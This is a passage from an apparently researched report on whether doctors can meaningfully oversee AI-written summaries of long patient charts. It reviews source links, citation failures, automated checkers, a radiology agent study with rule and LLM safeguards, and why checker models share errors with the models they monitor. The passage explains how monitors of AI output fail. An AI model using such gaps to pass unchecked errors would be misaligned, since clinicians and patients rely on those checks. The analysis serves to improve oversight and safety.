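- Competence: the doctor can recognise the error on seeing the evidence.
- Independent information: the doctor can compare the summary with something that did not come from the same software.
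- Authority: the doctor can correct or disregard the summary, and the correction takes effect.

The doctor's motivation also matters. Sterz and colleagues warn of a role conflict when the same person both uses a system to make decisions and oversees it. A doctor who opens a summary to save time has both roles. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the four conditions and suggests that designers can encourage the right intentions by making oversight motivating and satisfying.

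Oversight can be more or less effective, and a doctor may meet the conditions for effective oversight of one error in a summary but not another. If the summary wrongly describes a patient's aortic stenosis as moderate, a cardiologist with two minutes can open the ultrasound report and correct it. The same cardiologist has almost no chance of finding, in those two minutes, a nine-year-old note about a reaction to contrast dye that the summary left out.

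*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Considering all the relevant information in a long chart could take a doctor hours.

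### Sign-off, monitoring and blame

Sign-off shows only that someone approved the output. It does not prove that the doctor had authority over it, since the doctor may have what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, choices that seem to give influence but make no real difference. For example, a doctor may edit a summary, but the error may return if the software writes a new one from the same notes the next day.

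Monitoring a system as a whole is a separate task from reviewing individual summaries. It can show a hospital that one summary in ten omits an allergy, but not which ones. Hospitals cannot count on their usual safety reports for this monitoring. Patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but clinical AI tools are largely invisible to them (Duke-Margolis, 2026). Penn LDI's *In the Loop or on the Loop* describes a 2025 symposium on whether clinicians should stay "in the loop" and control final decisions, or give up some control and keep continuous oversight.

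A person can also bear the blame for a system without overseeing it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, except that the operator absorbs blame and protects the technology rather than the driver. In one of its cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water. News coverage focused on human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators inferred it from another tank, which was misleading because it stayed full. A doctor with an incomplete summary could similarly be misled and then blamed.

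Operators do not always get the blame. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. The operators' only sign of the malfunction was that patients reported pain. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. A doctor who signs a summary may be more exposed to blame than those operators were, because the signature suggests that the doctor could have known about an error. Elish's cases show that misplaced blame occurs, but not how often, and the article deals with public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

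Green argues that oversight policies encourage this shift. A vendor can promote an algorithm as better than people and, when it fails, blame the person who was supposed to check it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators and said the technology had not failed.

Sterz and colleagues define a person as morally responsible for an outcome only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A doctor who could not have found an omission lacked epistemic access, and so is not morally responsible for it by that definition, though a court may still find the doctor liable. Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins, quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), says that assistive AI risks placing "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians".

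### The argument that review is nominal

The conditions above support a sceptical argument about summaries of very large records:

1. Oversight requires a real chance of detecting error.
2. Detecting omissions requires the source record.
3. Doctors cannot read the source record in the time available.
4. A doctor's approval of a summary is therefore not oversight of it.

Accountability can make people more attentive, as Sterz and colleagues agree, so those who must answer for a summary may take more care with it. It also gives patients someone to complain to. A defender of review could therefore argue that oversight does not require a real chance of detecting error. But attention helps only if the reviewer can see signs of an error, and a right to complain helps patients only after they have been harmed.

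It is harder to say how large a "real chance" has to be. Reviewers also introduce errors into a share *h* of correct summaries, so review lowers the number of errors only if they catch more than *h*(1 − *e*)/*e* of them, where *e* is the share of summaries with an error. If *h* is 1%, they must catch more than 9% of errors when 10% of summaries contain one, and more than 99% when 1% do. Reviewers will struggle to reach 99%, but a lower rate could still be worthwhile if they catch the dangerous errors.

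To detect an omission, a doctor needs information independent of the summary. For many facts, the patient, another document or a family doctor's memory can provide it, as well as the source record. For the dye reaction, the record may be the only source.

Even the patient's record may contain text written by AI. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers inserted AI-generated content into hospital records that predate LLMs, then had LLMs process the records. The inserted content changed later summaries, which included tentative diagnoses that nothing else in the record supported. Standard quality measures did not detect this. A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and agreed with the automated evaluator in 22 cases about whether the summaries repeated such diagnoses. Because the inserted content was synthetic, the experiment does not show how common the problem is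 in hospitals. But when a doctor traces a doubtful diagnosis back to a note, the note may seem to confirm it even though an LLM wrote the note too.

The claim about reading time holds for most patients with long histories. About three quarters of the Wisconsin emergency charts in 2022 would have taken 50 minutes or more to read. A doctor can search for specific facts instead of reading everything, but a search catches only omissions that the doctor thinks of, and only if the note uses the expected word.

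A hospital could also give doctors more time to review, but it would then lose much of the time savings it bought the software for. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients with chronic diseases followed their treatment. The screen showed each section beside charts of the underlying data. The physicians changed only about 8% of the content and found one minor problem. Yet they rated the time and effort saved at 4.79 out of 10, where 5 meant no change from writing the report themselves, which usually took at least 15 minutes.

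Zhang and colleagues call this an accountability paradox, because physicians felt obliged to verify everything no matter how accurate the drafts were. The evidence is thin, since it consists of ratings rather than measured times, and one physician's average of 4.00 lowered the result. But the drafts drew only on medication lists, device readings and a short dialogue, so fully verifying a summary of a long chart would surely take longer.

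A doctor's approval of a summary can count as oversight of the statements the doctor checks, but not of what the summary leaves out, unless the doctor has searched for the missing information or would learn it some other way. Oversight is fairly called nominal when an emergency physician signs a general summary of a stranger's 58,000-word chart, but not when a family doctor who has known the patient for twenty years reads a summary of last week's hospital stay.

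### When doctors rely on what they have not checked

A rule that doctors may rely only on what they can oversee would rule out much of ordinary medicine, as well as AI summaries of data too large to read. A doctor who reads a potassium value does not need to check the laboratory analyser, because laboratory staff do that by running control samples with known values. A doctor who finds the result surprising can also order the test again.

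A consultant who hears a resident's five-minute account of a patient also relies on someone else's selection of facts. The consultant can question the resident, examine the patient and consider how reliable the resident has been before. Doctors also supervise other colleagues without repeating all their work. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes arrangements for nurse practitioners and physician assistants that range from independent practice to direct supervision. In collaborative practice, which falls between the two, a written agreement sets out what the practitioner may do and may require a physician to review some charts or prescriptions.

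A geneticist never sees the 100 billion letters of the raw reads, but a laboratory can test its software on reference samples with known variants and confirm an important variant by a second method. It can also list in the report the genes that the machine did not read often enough to judge, which is much less dangerous than leaving them out without saying so.

The radiologist's case is different because radiologists look at the source images. At ten images a second, one pass through a 500-image CT scan takes 50 seconds, and 12,000 MRI images would take 20 minutes. A record's size in bytes therefore does not prevent oversight if a trained person can take it in quickly. But looking is not enough, since radiologists in the mammography studies missed cancers in images they were reviewing.

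| Who relies on what | Known error rate | Who answers for errors | How to cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor on a laboratory analyser | Yes, from control samples | The laboratory | Repeat the test |
| Consultant on a resident's account | Roughly, from experience | The resident and the consultant | Question the resident, examine the patient |
| Geneticist on sequencing software | Yes, from reference samples | The laboratory | Confirm the variant by a second method |
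| Radiologist on a quick look at each image | Partly, from audits | The radiologist | Ask for a second reading |
| Doctor on an AI summary of a long chart | Sometimes for false statements, rarely for omissions | Mainly the doctor | Search the chart, or read it for hours |

Only part of what justifies trust in the other cases applies to AI summaries. Stanford estimates how many unsupported claims its summaries contain but does not count omissions. Any error rate also requires agreement about what is correct. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) illustrates this with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The diagnosis depends partly on whether plasma cells make up at least 10% of the bone marrow, but experts disagree about which borderline cells count. A model with 94% accuracy matches the experts' labels 94% of the time, and those labels are partly a matter of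 convention. Omission rates have the same problem because clinicians often disagree about which omissions matter.

No intermediary is accountable for an AI summary the way a laboratory is for its analyser. According to the Digital Medicine Society, legal and professional standards still place responsibility for AI-influenced decisions on the physician. Generating the summary again is a weak test of its accuracy. If a date filter removed the note about the dye reaction, every new summary will omit it, and agreement between them will be falsely reassuring.

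A hospital could fix some of this by having software list every recorded reaction to drugs and contrast dye, measuring how many it misses on charts that people have read in full, and making a department answerable for the result. Doctors could then rely on the list much as they rely on a lab's potassium value. Doing the same for a general summary is much harder because what it needs to include changes with every patient and question.

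### Google's study of physician oversight

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE, an AI system that takes a patient's history and writes an account for a physician to review afterwards. It runs on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and interviews patients by text chat. It is not allowed to give them a diagnosis or treatment advice, and a separate component screens each reply for both. After the interview, it writes a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The physician sees the note and draft message beside the full transcript, can edit them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

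Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios, going through each one once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers had to follow the same rules as g-AMIE. Experienced primary care physicians reviewed the notes without knowing who had produced them, and were told to act as if they were responsible for the outcome. Other physicians then rated the results.

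After review, the raters judged overall quality favourably in 68.3% of g-AMIE's cases, compared with 35.0% for the early-career physicians and 43.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The reviewers accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios.

The review did not reliably help. Reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Edits improved 12 of the early-career physicians' diagnoses. Some of this difference is expected, because a good draft has more room to get worse. Edits to g-AMIE's plans tended to improve the follow-up recommendations but worsen the choice of tests. The raters also thought reviewers failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases.

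Reviewers did better with invented details. Vedadi and colleagues say reviewers consistently corrected these, though the finding is qualitative. This is plausible because they could compare each statement with a short transcript. A question that g-AMIE never asked is harder to notice. On average, its interviews covered 64.2% of the warning symptoms listed for each scenario, more than either human group covered, although a good clinician would not ask about all of them. A reviewer who noticed a gap could request a follow-up but could not contact the patient directly.

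Review took about 40% less time than a full text consultation, but the consultation times came from an earlier study. The reviewers had no specific training for the task and may have disagreed with the raters about what a good note should contain, so some edits that the raters marked down may have been reasonable. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

The reviewers could read the whole source, were competent to judge it and had the authority to change the result. Their difficulties suggest that review can fail to improve the output even when these conditions are met. The study cannot show how they would have done with a chart too long to read in full.

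### Verify everything, or rely on other safeguards

BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use, but objects that this gives another task to people already at the limits of their time and attention. According to an opinion article in Chief Healthcare Executive (2026), human experts should always verify AI outputs and investigate the sources of their conclusions. The best reason for such a strict rule is that most hospitals do not know how often their summaries omit something important, so they cannot tell which ones are safe to leave unchecked.

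Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* reports that two health-system leaders rejected the rule at a conference in April 2026. Michael Pfeffer, chief information and digital officer of Stanford Health Care, said that keeping a human in the loop is not feasible, or even necessary, in every instance. Pfeffer said physicians increasingly trust AI and will not check every summary and citation. Pfeffer sees the human role as critical at the point of action, for example when AI detects that a patient is deteriorating from dehydration and a clinician has to give fluids.

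Sri Adusumalli, chief health information officer of Penn Medicine, said that health systems treat the human in the loop as a safeguard, although people are "terrible at vigilance". He called this reliance "not sustainable" and said there are not enough humans. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) had made a similar case and proposed designs to support clinicians' vigilance. Pfeffer and Adusumalli spoke on a panel and presented no data on summaries, and their organisations benefit if AI needs less checking. But their description of what doctors will do fits the evidence on reading time.

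Pfeffer's example works because the clinician who gives the fluids can examine the patient first, and that examination, which is independent of the AI, may reveal a false alarm. A check at the point of action is less useful when the AI has missed a reason not to act. For example, examining an unconscious patient on the scanner table won't reveal a past reaction to contrast dye. The hospital can reduce this risk by requiring a specific check before the action, such as a search of the allergy record before every contrast injection.

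Green proposes moving the burden of proof from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify the choice in writing and provide evidence that people can oversee the algorithm as planned. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green argues that the agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent correction.

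Green's evidence comes largely from predictions, such as risk scores that judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant. People often make worse decisions when they override these scores. Checking a date or a drug dose against a note is easier than predicting whether someone will reoffend, so Green's pessimism applies less to false statements in a summary than to omissions. But Green's demand for evidence still applies to summaries. A hospital could give its doctors summaries with known omissions, allow them the usual one to five minutes, and count how many omissions they find. If they find very few, the hospital should not list their review as a safeguard against omissions.

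## Source links and automated checkers

Doctors spend much of their time verifying a summary on finding the evidence. A source link shortens the search by connecting a statement in the summary to the passage or image it is based on. An automated checker compares the summary with the source record, before or after a clinician sees it, so the doctor can concentrate on doubtful statements.

Source links could save doctors a lot of time when they check summaries. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians compared 13,290 statements from hospital summaries with the patients' notes, and three clinicians judged each statement. They could search the notes by keyword but had no links. The work took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per judgement. At that rate, a doctor would need more than an hour and a half to check a summary with 40 statements. If links cut the time to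 ten seconds per statement, the same check would take less than seven minutes. The ten-second figure is an assumption, and it holds only if each link leads to the right sentence.

### How software makes a source link

One method, based on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), finds the evidence before the LLM writes. The software numbers the retrieved passages and instructs the LLM to use only these and to cite by number the passage that supports each statement. The software then displays the numbers as links. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* notes that LLMs can still hallucinate when given the right passages, and that retrieval alone does not validate each claim in a long answer.

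In the other method, the LLM writes the summary first, and software then looks for source passages that resemble each statement. This works with text from any LLM, but a passage can resemble a statement without supporting it. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes a test in which eight people used linked passages to check LLM answers about documents. They rated passages from an ordinary similarity search 3.1 out of 5 for usefulness on average. One participant complained that the passages looked like search results and did not explain the answer. When the linked text was not enough, participants often went back to searching by keyword.

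Links also differ in precision. If a link leads to a whole note of 3,000 words, the doctor may have to read for up to 12 minutes. With a short quotation beside the statement, the doctor doesn't need to click, and software can confirm that the quoted words occur in the record by a simple text comparison. ChatEHR had no such links in its first months of general use at Stanford. Shah and colleagues plan to add automatic citations to the exact location of each fact.

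### How a link can mislead

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's intended use. A link can lead to a real source that doesn't support the claim or isn't adequate for that use.

The most basic failure is a link to the wrong passage. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), GPT-4 recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for an older type of defibrillator and cited a source that covered only the newer type. Even with web search, up to 30% of GPT-4's medical statements had no support in any source it cited.

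Newer models seldom cite irrelevant sources, but their sources often support only part of a statement. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 LLMs answer 222 synthetic questions from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, with an exact quotation attached to every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but the quotation included only the recommendation and the dose, not when to start. A reader who recognises the drug and dose in the quotation may not notice that the starting week is unsupported.

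Most of the unsupported details were probably true. When another LLM searched for the missing evidence in the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. The problem was therefore largely poor quotation. Zhang and colleagues also tried explicitly prompting models for quotations that covered every point of a claim. This helped most models but still left some details without a supporting quotation, and a doctor who wanted to verify those would have to search for the evidence.

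The third failure is the hardest to notice, because the linked passage is genuine and supports the statement but is out of date. Suppose a heart ultrasound in 2023 showed moderate aortic stenosis and another in 2026 showed that it had become severe. A summary that reports moderate stenosis can link to the 2023 report, which contains those words. An attentive doctor would see from the date that the finding might be outdated, but would discover the change only by searching for later reports.

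A link could harm the cancer patient with the forgotten reaction to contrast dye. If thirty later notes contain a copied "no known allergies", the summary can repeat the phrase and link to last month's note. The doctor clicks, finds the same words and becomes more confident, without opening the emergency note that records the reaction. Software could reduce this risk by showing entries that conflict with a statement beside those that support it. Links don't shorten the search for omissions, because a fact missing from the summary has no statement to link from.

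### The heart-failure pilot

Verma and colleagues tested linked summaries, written with their extract-then-abstract method, in a pilot with eight physicians. Each physician answered 19 questions about heart-failure history for each of eight patients, using only the EHR for some patients and the EHR plus a summary for others.

Physicians took an average of 9.45 minutes per patient with a summary and 10.30 minutes without one. They answered 86.7% of questions correctly with a summary and 88.1% without. Both differences could be due to chance. Practice reduced the time more than the summaries did, since the average fell from 12.5 minutes for a physician's first patient to 8.6 for the last.

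Physicians who used the summary for more of the questions finished faster. This does not prove the summary saved time, because they chose when to use it and may have done so when the answer was easy to find. Seven of the eight physicians expected the summaries to save them time in practice.

When physicians had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. This did not noticeably reduce their accuracy, but the researchers had not planted any errors, and a study of this size could easily miss a modest loss. The references were at the end of the summary and pointed to whole notes by type and date. Physicians valued them but had to scroll down to find a statement's source, and feedback included a request to show the source when the cursor is over the text. Every summary had references, so the pilot could not measure what the links contributed.

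*PaperTrail* (2026), a study outside medicine, compared ordinary citations with finer links that match each claim to evidence from the source. In the study, 26 researchers used an LLM to answer questions about scholarly papers. They trusted its output less with the finer links than with ordinary citations, but edited the text in much the same way. Time pressure, slow software and a complicated screen kept them from using the evidence properly, and doctors have at least as little time. Shah and colleagues warn that users may verify less as they get used to AI-generated content, and advise hospitals to track how often users open the source documents.

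### CORA: when a citation seems to support the AI

The most detailed evidence on how citations affect physicians comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, which answers dermatology questions with citations. For the physician study, CORA searched clinical guidelines and a textbook. An LLM judged whether the passages were sufficient and, if not, searched again, for up to three rounds in total. CORA then gave the ten best passages to a second LLM, Llama 4 Scout, which chose an answer and listed the passages it had used.

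Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

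Average accuracy combines two skills, following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Chanda and colleagues measured them separately, using only decisions in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's answer was right, but not both:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the physician switched to CORA's answer, out of those in which the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right.
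- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the physician kept the original answer, out of those in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong.

Ideally, both measures would be 100%. A physician who always followed CORA would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. The actual results were 64.3% and 64.6%, so physicians showed some ability to tell good advice from bad. The results differed greatly depending on whether the physician thought any citation supported CORA's answer.

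| Physician's behaviour | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA was wrong but a citation seemed to support it, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when no citation seemed to support it. The 95% confidence intervals for how often physicians kept their correct answer are 17% to 53% with such a citation and 79% to 100% without one. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain because the samples are small.

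The cause is also uncertain because the researchers did not assign supporting citations at random. Physicians judged the support themselves after seeing CORA's answer, and those already inclined to change their minds may have judged it more generously. Wrong answers that came with relevant-looking passages may also have been more plausible than other wrong answers. The study had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations and no group that only got a second chance to answer, so it cannot show how much of the 11.8-point gain came from the citations.

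When a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, following CORA was a sensible policy on average. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 such decisions in the table (84%), compared with 50 of the 75 (67%) where no citation seemed to support it. Physicians ended up with the right answer in 101 of the 144, and would have been right in 121 if they had always followed CORA. Apparent support was a useful sign that CORA was right, but physicians could not use it to identify which 23 of the 144 answers were wrong.

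CORA cited medical literature rather than a patient's chart. Doctors may judge links to a chart more accurately, because it is easier to see whether a cardiology note contains the word "severe" than whether a textbook passage settles a diagnosis. But a chart can also contain dozens of copies of an outdated allergy entry, which could make its links harder to judge. Physicians in the study also had to rate every citation and saw the relevant sentences highlighted, whereas doctors in a clinic can ignore the links.

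### How an automated checker works

VeriFact, which Stanford adapted to monitor ChatEHR, is a typical checker for AI summaries. The original version used one LLM, Llama 3.1 70B, for all the steps that need one. It works in three steps, and each can introduce errors:

1. It splits the summary into single facts. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, that had found no sign of several conditions, including an infection around the eye. VeriFact turned this into the claim that the heart ultrasound had shown no eye infection, which is nonsense.
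2. It retrieves entries from the record that seem relevant to each fact. If it retrieves too few, it can miss the evidence. Agreement with clinicians was 70.9% when VeriFact retrieved five entries per fact and 88.8% when it retrieved 50.
3. The LLM judges whether the retrieved entries support the fact, fail to support it or do not address it. In one example, VeriFact checked the claim that taking the wrong drug had caused a patient's confusion. It labelled the claim unsupported when the entries were in order of relevance, but supported when the same entries were in order of date.

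Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. For summaries written by an LLM, its verdicts matched the clinicians' consensus on 88.8% of single facts and 92.7% of whole sentences. Individual clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5% and 84.7%, respectively. The comparison slightly favours VeriFact, because a consensus of several clinicians is more stable than one clinician's opinion.

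A checker can also agree closely with clinicians and still catch few errors. If 90% of the statements in a summary are supported, a program that labels every statement as supported will be right 90% of the time and catch no errors. Clinicians themselves disagreed most about the doubtful statements, with only 34.0% agreement on the single facts that at least one of them had labelled as unsupported. This is partly due to selection, since that group includes many of the disagreements by definition. But it means that the clinicians' labels are the weakest standard for the statements a checker is meant to catch.

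VeriFact treats everything in the record as true. If a doctor corrected a diagnosis last year, VeriFact can still count the earlier notes as support for the mistaken one.

An imperfect checker can still save a doctor time. Suppose a summary has 40 statements, two of them false, and the checker flags 90% of the false statements and 10% of the true ones. On average, it will flag 1.8 false statements and 3.8 true ones. Only about a third of the flags are correct, but the doctor has five or six statements to look up instead of 40. At half a minute each, that takes about three minutes instead of 20. However, on average, one summary in five will contain a false statement that the checker didn't flag, and the doctor is unlikely to check it.

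### Rules and an LLM checker for radiology agents

Checkers matter more when AI acts without waiting for a doctor. An AI agent is an LLM that can use software tools, for example to write an entry in a patient's record. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues tested six such agents in October 2026 (*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, 2026). The agents recorded who had been told about a finding, prepared drafts for meetings about cancer patients, and updated the status of follow-up scans.

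The team wrote 48 synthetic cases and, for 43 of them, a second version in which one document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as the wrong side of the body in a transfer letter. Each agent worked through all 91 versions under three conditions. In the first, the software enforced only basic checks, such as whether the agent had permission to act. In the second, it also applied 11 fixed rules, for example that a cited source must exist and be current. In the third, an LLM, Gemma-4-31B, also checked each entry that passed the rules for problems such as overstated certainty, contradictions and missing findings. When a safeguard blocked an entry, the agent received the reason and could revise its work.

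| Safeguards | Attempts with a high-severity error | Blocked actions | Blocks that stopped an actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic checks only | 19.4% | None | None |
| Fixed rules added | 16.7% | 196 | 36% |
| Fixed rules and LLM checker added | 13.2% | 595 | 32% |

Together, the rules and the LLM checker prevented about a third of the high-severity errors, those that could immediately affect a patient's care. The reduction from the rules alone could be due to chance. About two thirds of the blocks were unnecessary. These unnecessary blocks did not noticeably reduce the number of tasks the agents completed correctly, because the agents could try again. In a hospital, though, each one would require another revision or a human review.

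In one case, a CT scan had shown an unexpected blood clot in the lungs, and nobody had recorded telling the referring doctor. A report on the previous day's chest X-ray mentioned a phone call about a different finding. One agent included that finding in its overview of the CT scan and marked it as communicated, which could have led a reader to think that someone had already passed on the CT results. A fixed rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination. The agent then removed the entry and asked for someone to report the clot in person.

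Rules of this kind work well when the error lies in where a statement comes from. They cannot detect a plausible but false statement from the right patient's file. Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the attempts that included one, and did so equally often whether or not they later made a high-severity error. In 58% of the written high-severity errors in those attempts, the agent cited the misleading document as its source. In those cases, a source link would have taken a doctor to a real passage that supported the error.

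When the team replaced the checker, Gemma, with the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the agents, errors did not fall further, although the estimate is imprecise. The choice of agent affected the error rate more than the safeguards did. With only the basic checks, the rate of high-severity errors ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3. The cases were synthetic and deliberately difficult, so these rates do not predict how often the agents would make errors in a hospital.

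### Checking for omissions

VeriFact starts from the summary and searches the record, so it can only examine what the summary contains. A check for omissions has to start from the record. Comparing every sentence of the record with the summary would produce far too many alerts, because a good summary leaves most sentences out. A more practical check covers a short list of key facts:

1. Clinicians decide which kinds of fact a summary must never omit, such as severe reactions, blood thinners, implanted devices and abnormal findings that still need follow-up.
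2. A separate program extracts every fact of these kinds from the full source record, with its date and location.
3. The software looks for each extracted fact in the summary and labels it as present, contradicted or missing.
4. The doctor sees the missing and contradicted facts, each with a source link.

Using a program to extract facts from the chart, then asking an LLM judge whether the summary contains each one, should work better than asking an LLM whether the summary has left anything out. The LLM judges that Fox and colleagues tested did little better than chance at that broader task. Once a program has extracted "severe reaction to contrast dye", the judge only has to decide whether the summary contains it. The expected improvement is an inference from their results, and a hospital would need to test the whole procedure on its own charts.

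The extraction has to be independent of the summary. If a two-year date limit removes the emergency note, and the summary and the checker both use that shortened record, the checker will report that no reaction is missing. The extraction program also has to report a severe reaction even if many later notes contain "no known allergies".

This method will still miss a rare but decisive fact if that kind of fact is not on the list, and each added category brings more alerts, which a busy doctor may start to ignore. Eminovic and colleagues' LLM checker also looked for relevant omissions when an agent reported that a task was complete, but the researchers classed most omissions as medium severity, so their main result does not show how well this part worked.

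### Why two models may not give two independent checks

A second model helps only if it catches errors that the first one makes. Suppose the summariser and the checker each miss a share *p* of the key facts in a record. If their errors are independent, both miss the same fact with probability *p*². If the errors have a correlation *ρ* (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), the share that both miss is

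*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured such correlations among ten LLM judges and found an average of 0.21 between pairs. The table applies this value and others to 10,000 key facts.

| Arrangement | Facts lost if each model misses 5% | Facts lost if each model misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 500 | 100 |
| Checker with independent errors | 25 | 1 |
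| Checker with a correlation of 0.21 | 125 | 22 |
| Checker with a correlation of 0.5 | 263 | 51 |
| Checker with identical errors | 500 | 100 |

With a correlation of 0.21, the checker recovers at least three quarters of the lost facts, so it is well worth having. But a hospital that assumed the two models' errors were independent would expect to lose 25 facts and would lose 125. The gap is wider for more accurate models, because two such models with independent errors would almost never make the same mistake.

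Adding more checkers brings diminishing returns for the same reason. *n* checkers provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Ten checkers with a correlation of 0.21 are therefore equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, which is the figure Hossain and colleagues report. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two AI systems, one system seemed significantly better only because the analysis ignored the checkers' shared errors.

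Choosing a different model may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or underlying architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If progress reduced *p* from 5% to 1% but raised the correlation from 0.21 to 0.5, the number of lost facts in the example would fall from 125 to 51. At the old correlation, it would fall to 22. Patients would still be safer, but by less than the improvement in each model's accuracy suggests.

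Even a different type of model can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with specialised decision models. The LLMs repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the decision models, and combining the two types brought little gain. The study could not establish why. Both types may have read the instructions too literally, or the human raters may have disagreed with each other, in which case some of the shared "errors" may not be errors.

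None of these correlations is for a summariser and a checker working on the same patient's chart, where the correlation could be higher or lower. It will certainly be high if both programs receive the same incomplete input. A hospital can probably make the checker more independent by giving it a different source of information than by giving it a different model. For example, a simple rule that reads the coded allergy list and pharmacy records will make mistakes, but for different reasons from an LLM that reads notes.

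### Who checks the checker

People have to test a checker against hand-labelled examples before a hospital can rely on it. Zhang and colleagues had two members of their team label 70 claims without seeing the LLM judge's verdicts. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.85 between the two annotators, 0.86 between the judge and one annotator, and 0.81 between the judge and the other. Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share.

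Testing a checker on long charts takes much more work. The 1,618 hours of work for VeriFact covered 100 patients with a median of 25 notes each, while the median emergency chart in Wisconsin had 359 notes in 2022. A hospital can save some of this work when testing for omissions by deleting known facts from good summaries and counting how many the checker reports. It would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model. The test can still miss a weakness that the people who chose the deleted facts did not think of.

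The doctor who receives the checker's report is the last safeguard, but even with that help may be no more accurate than the AI alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people recruited online four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants answered alone, questioned an LLM, and then gave a final answer. They knew that the LLM was usually but not always right, and its answer was correct for exactly three of the four questions. Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% before the conversation to 71% afterwards, still below the LLM's 75%.

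Half of the participants also read the LLM's arguments for both possible answers before they questioned it. Their overall accuracy was not clearly different, at 73% compared with 69% for the others. But they did better than the others on the questions the LLM had got wrong. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation, though it gives some support to screens that show evidence both for and against a statement.

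In a second experiment, participants researched GPT-4's answers online, and half of them also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. The guidance did not help overall. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. A hospital should therefore not treat doctors' confidence after opening the links as evidence that they caught the errors.

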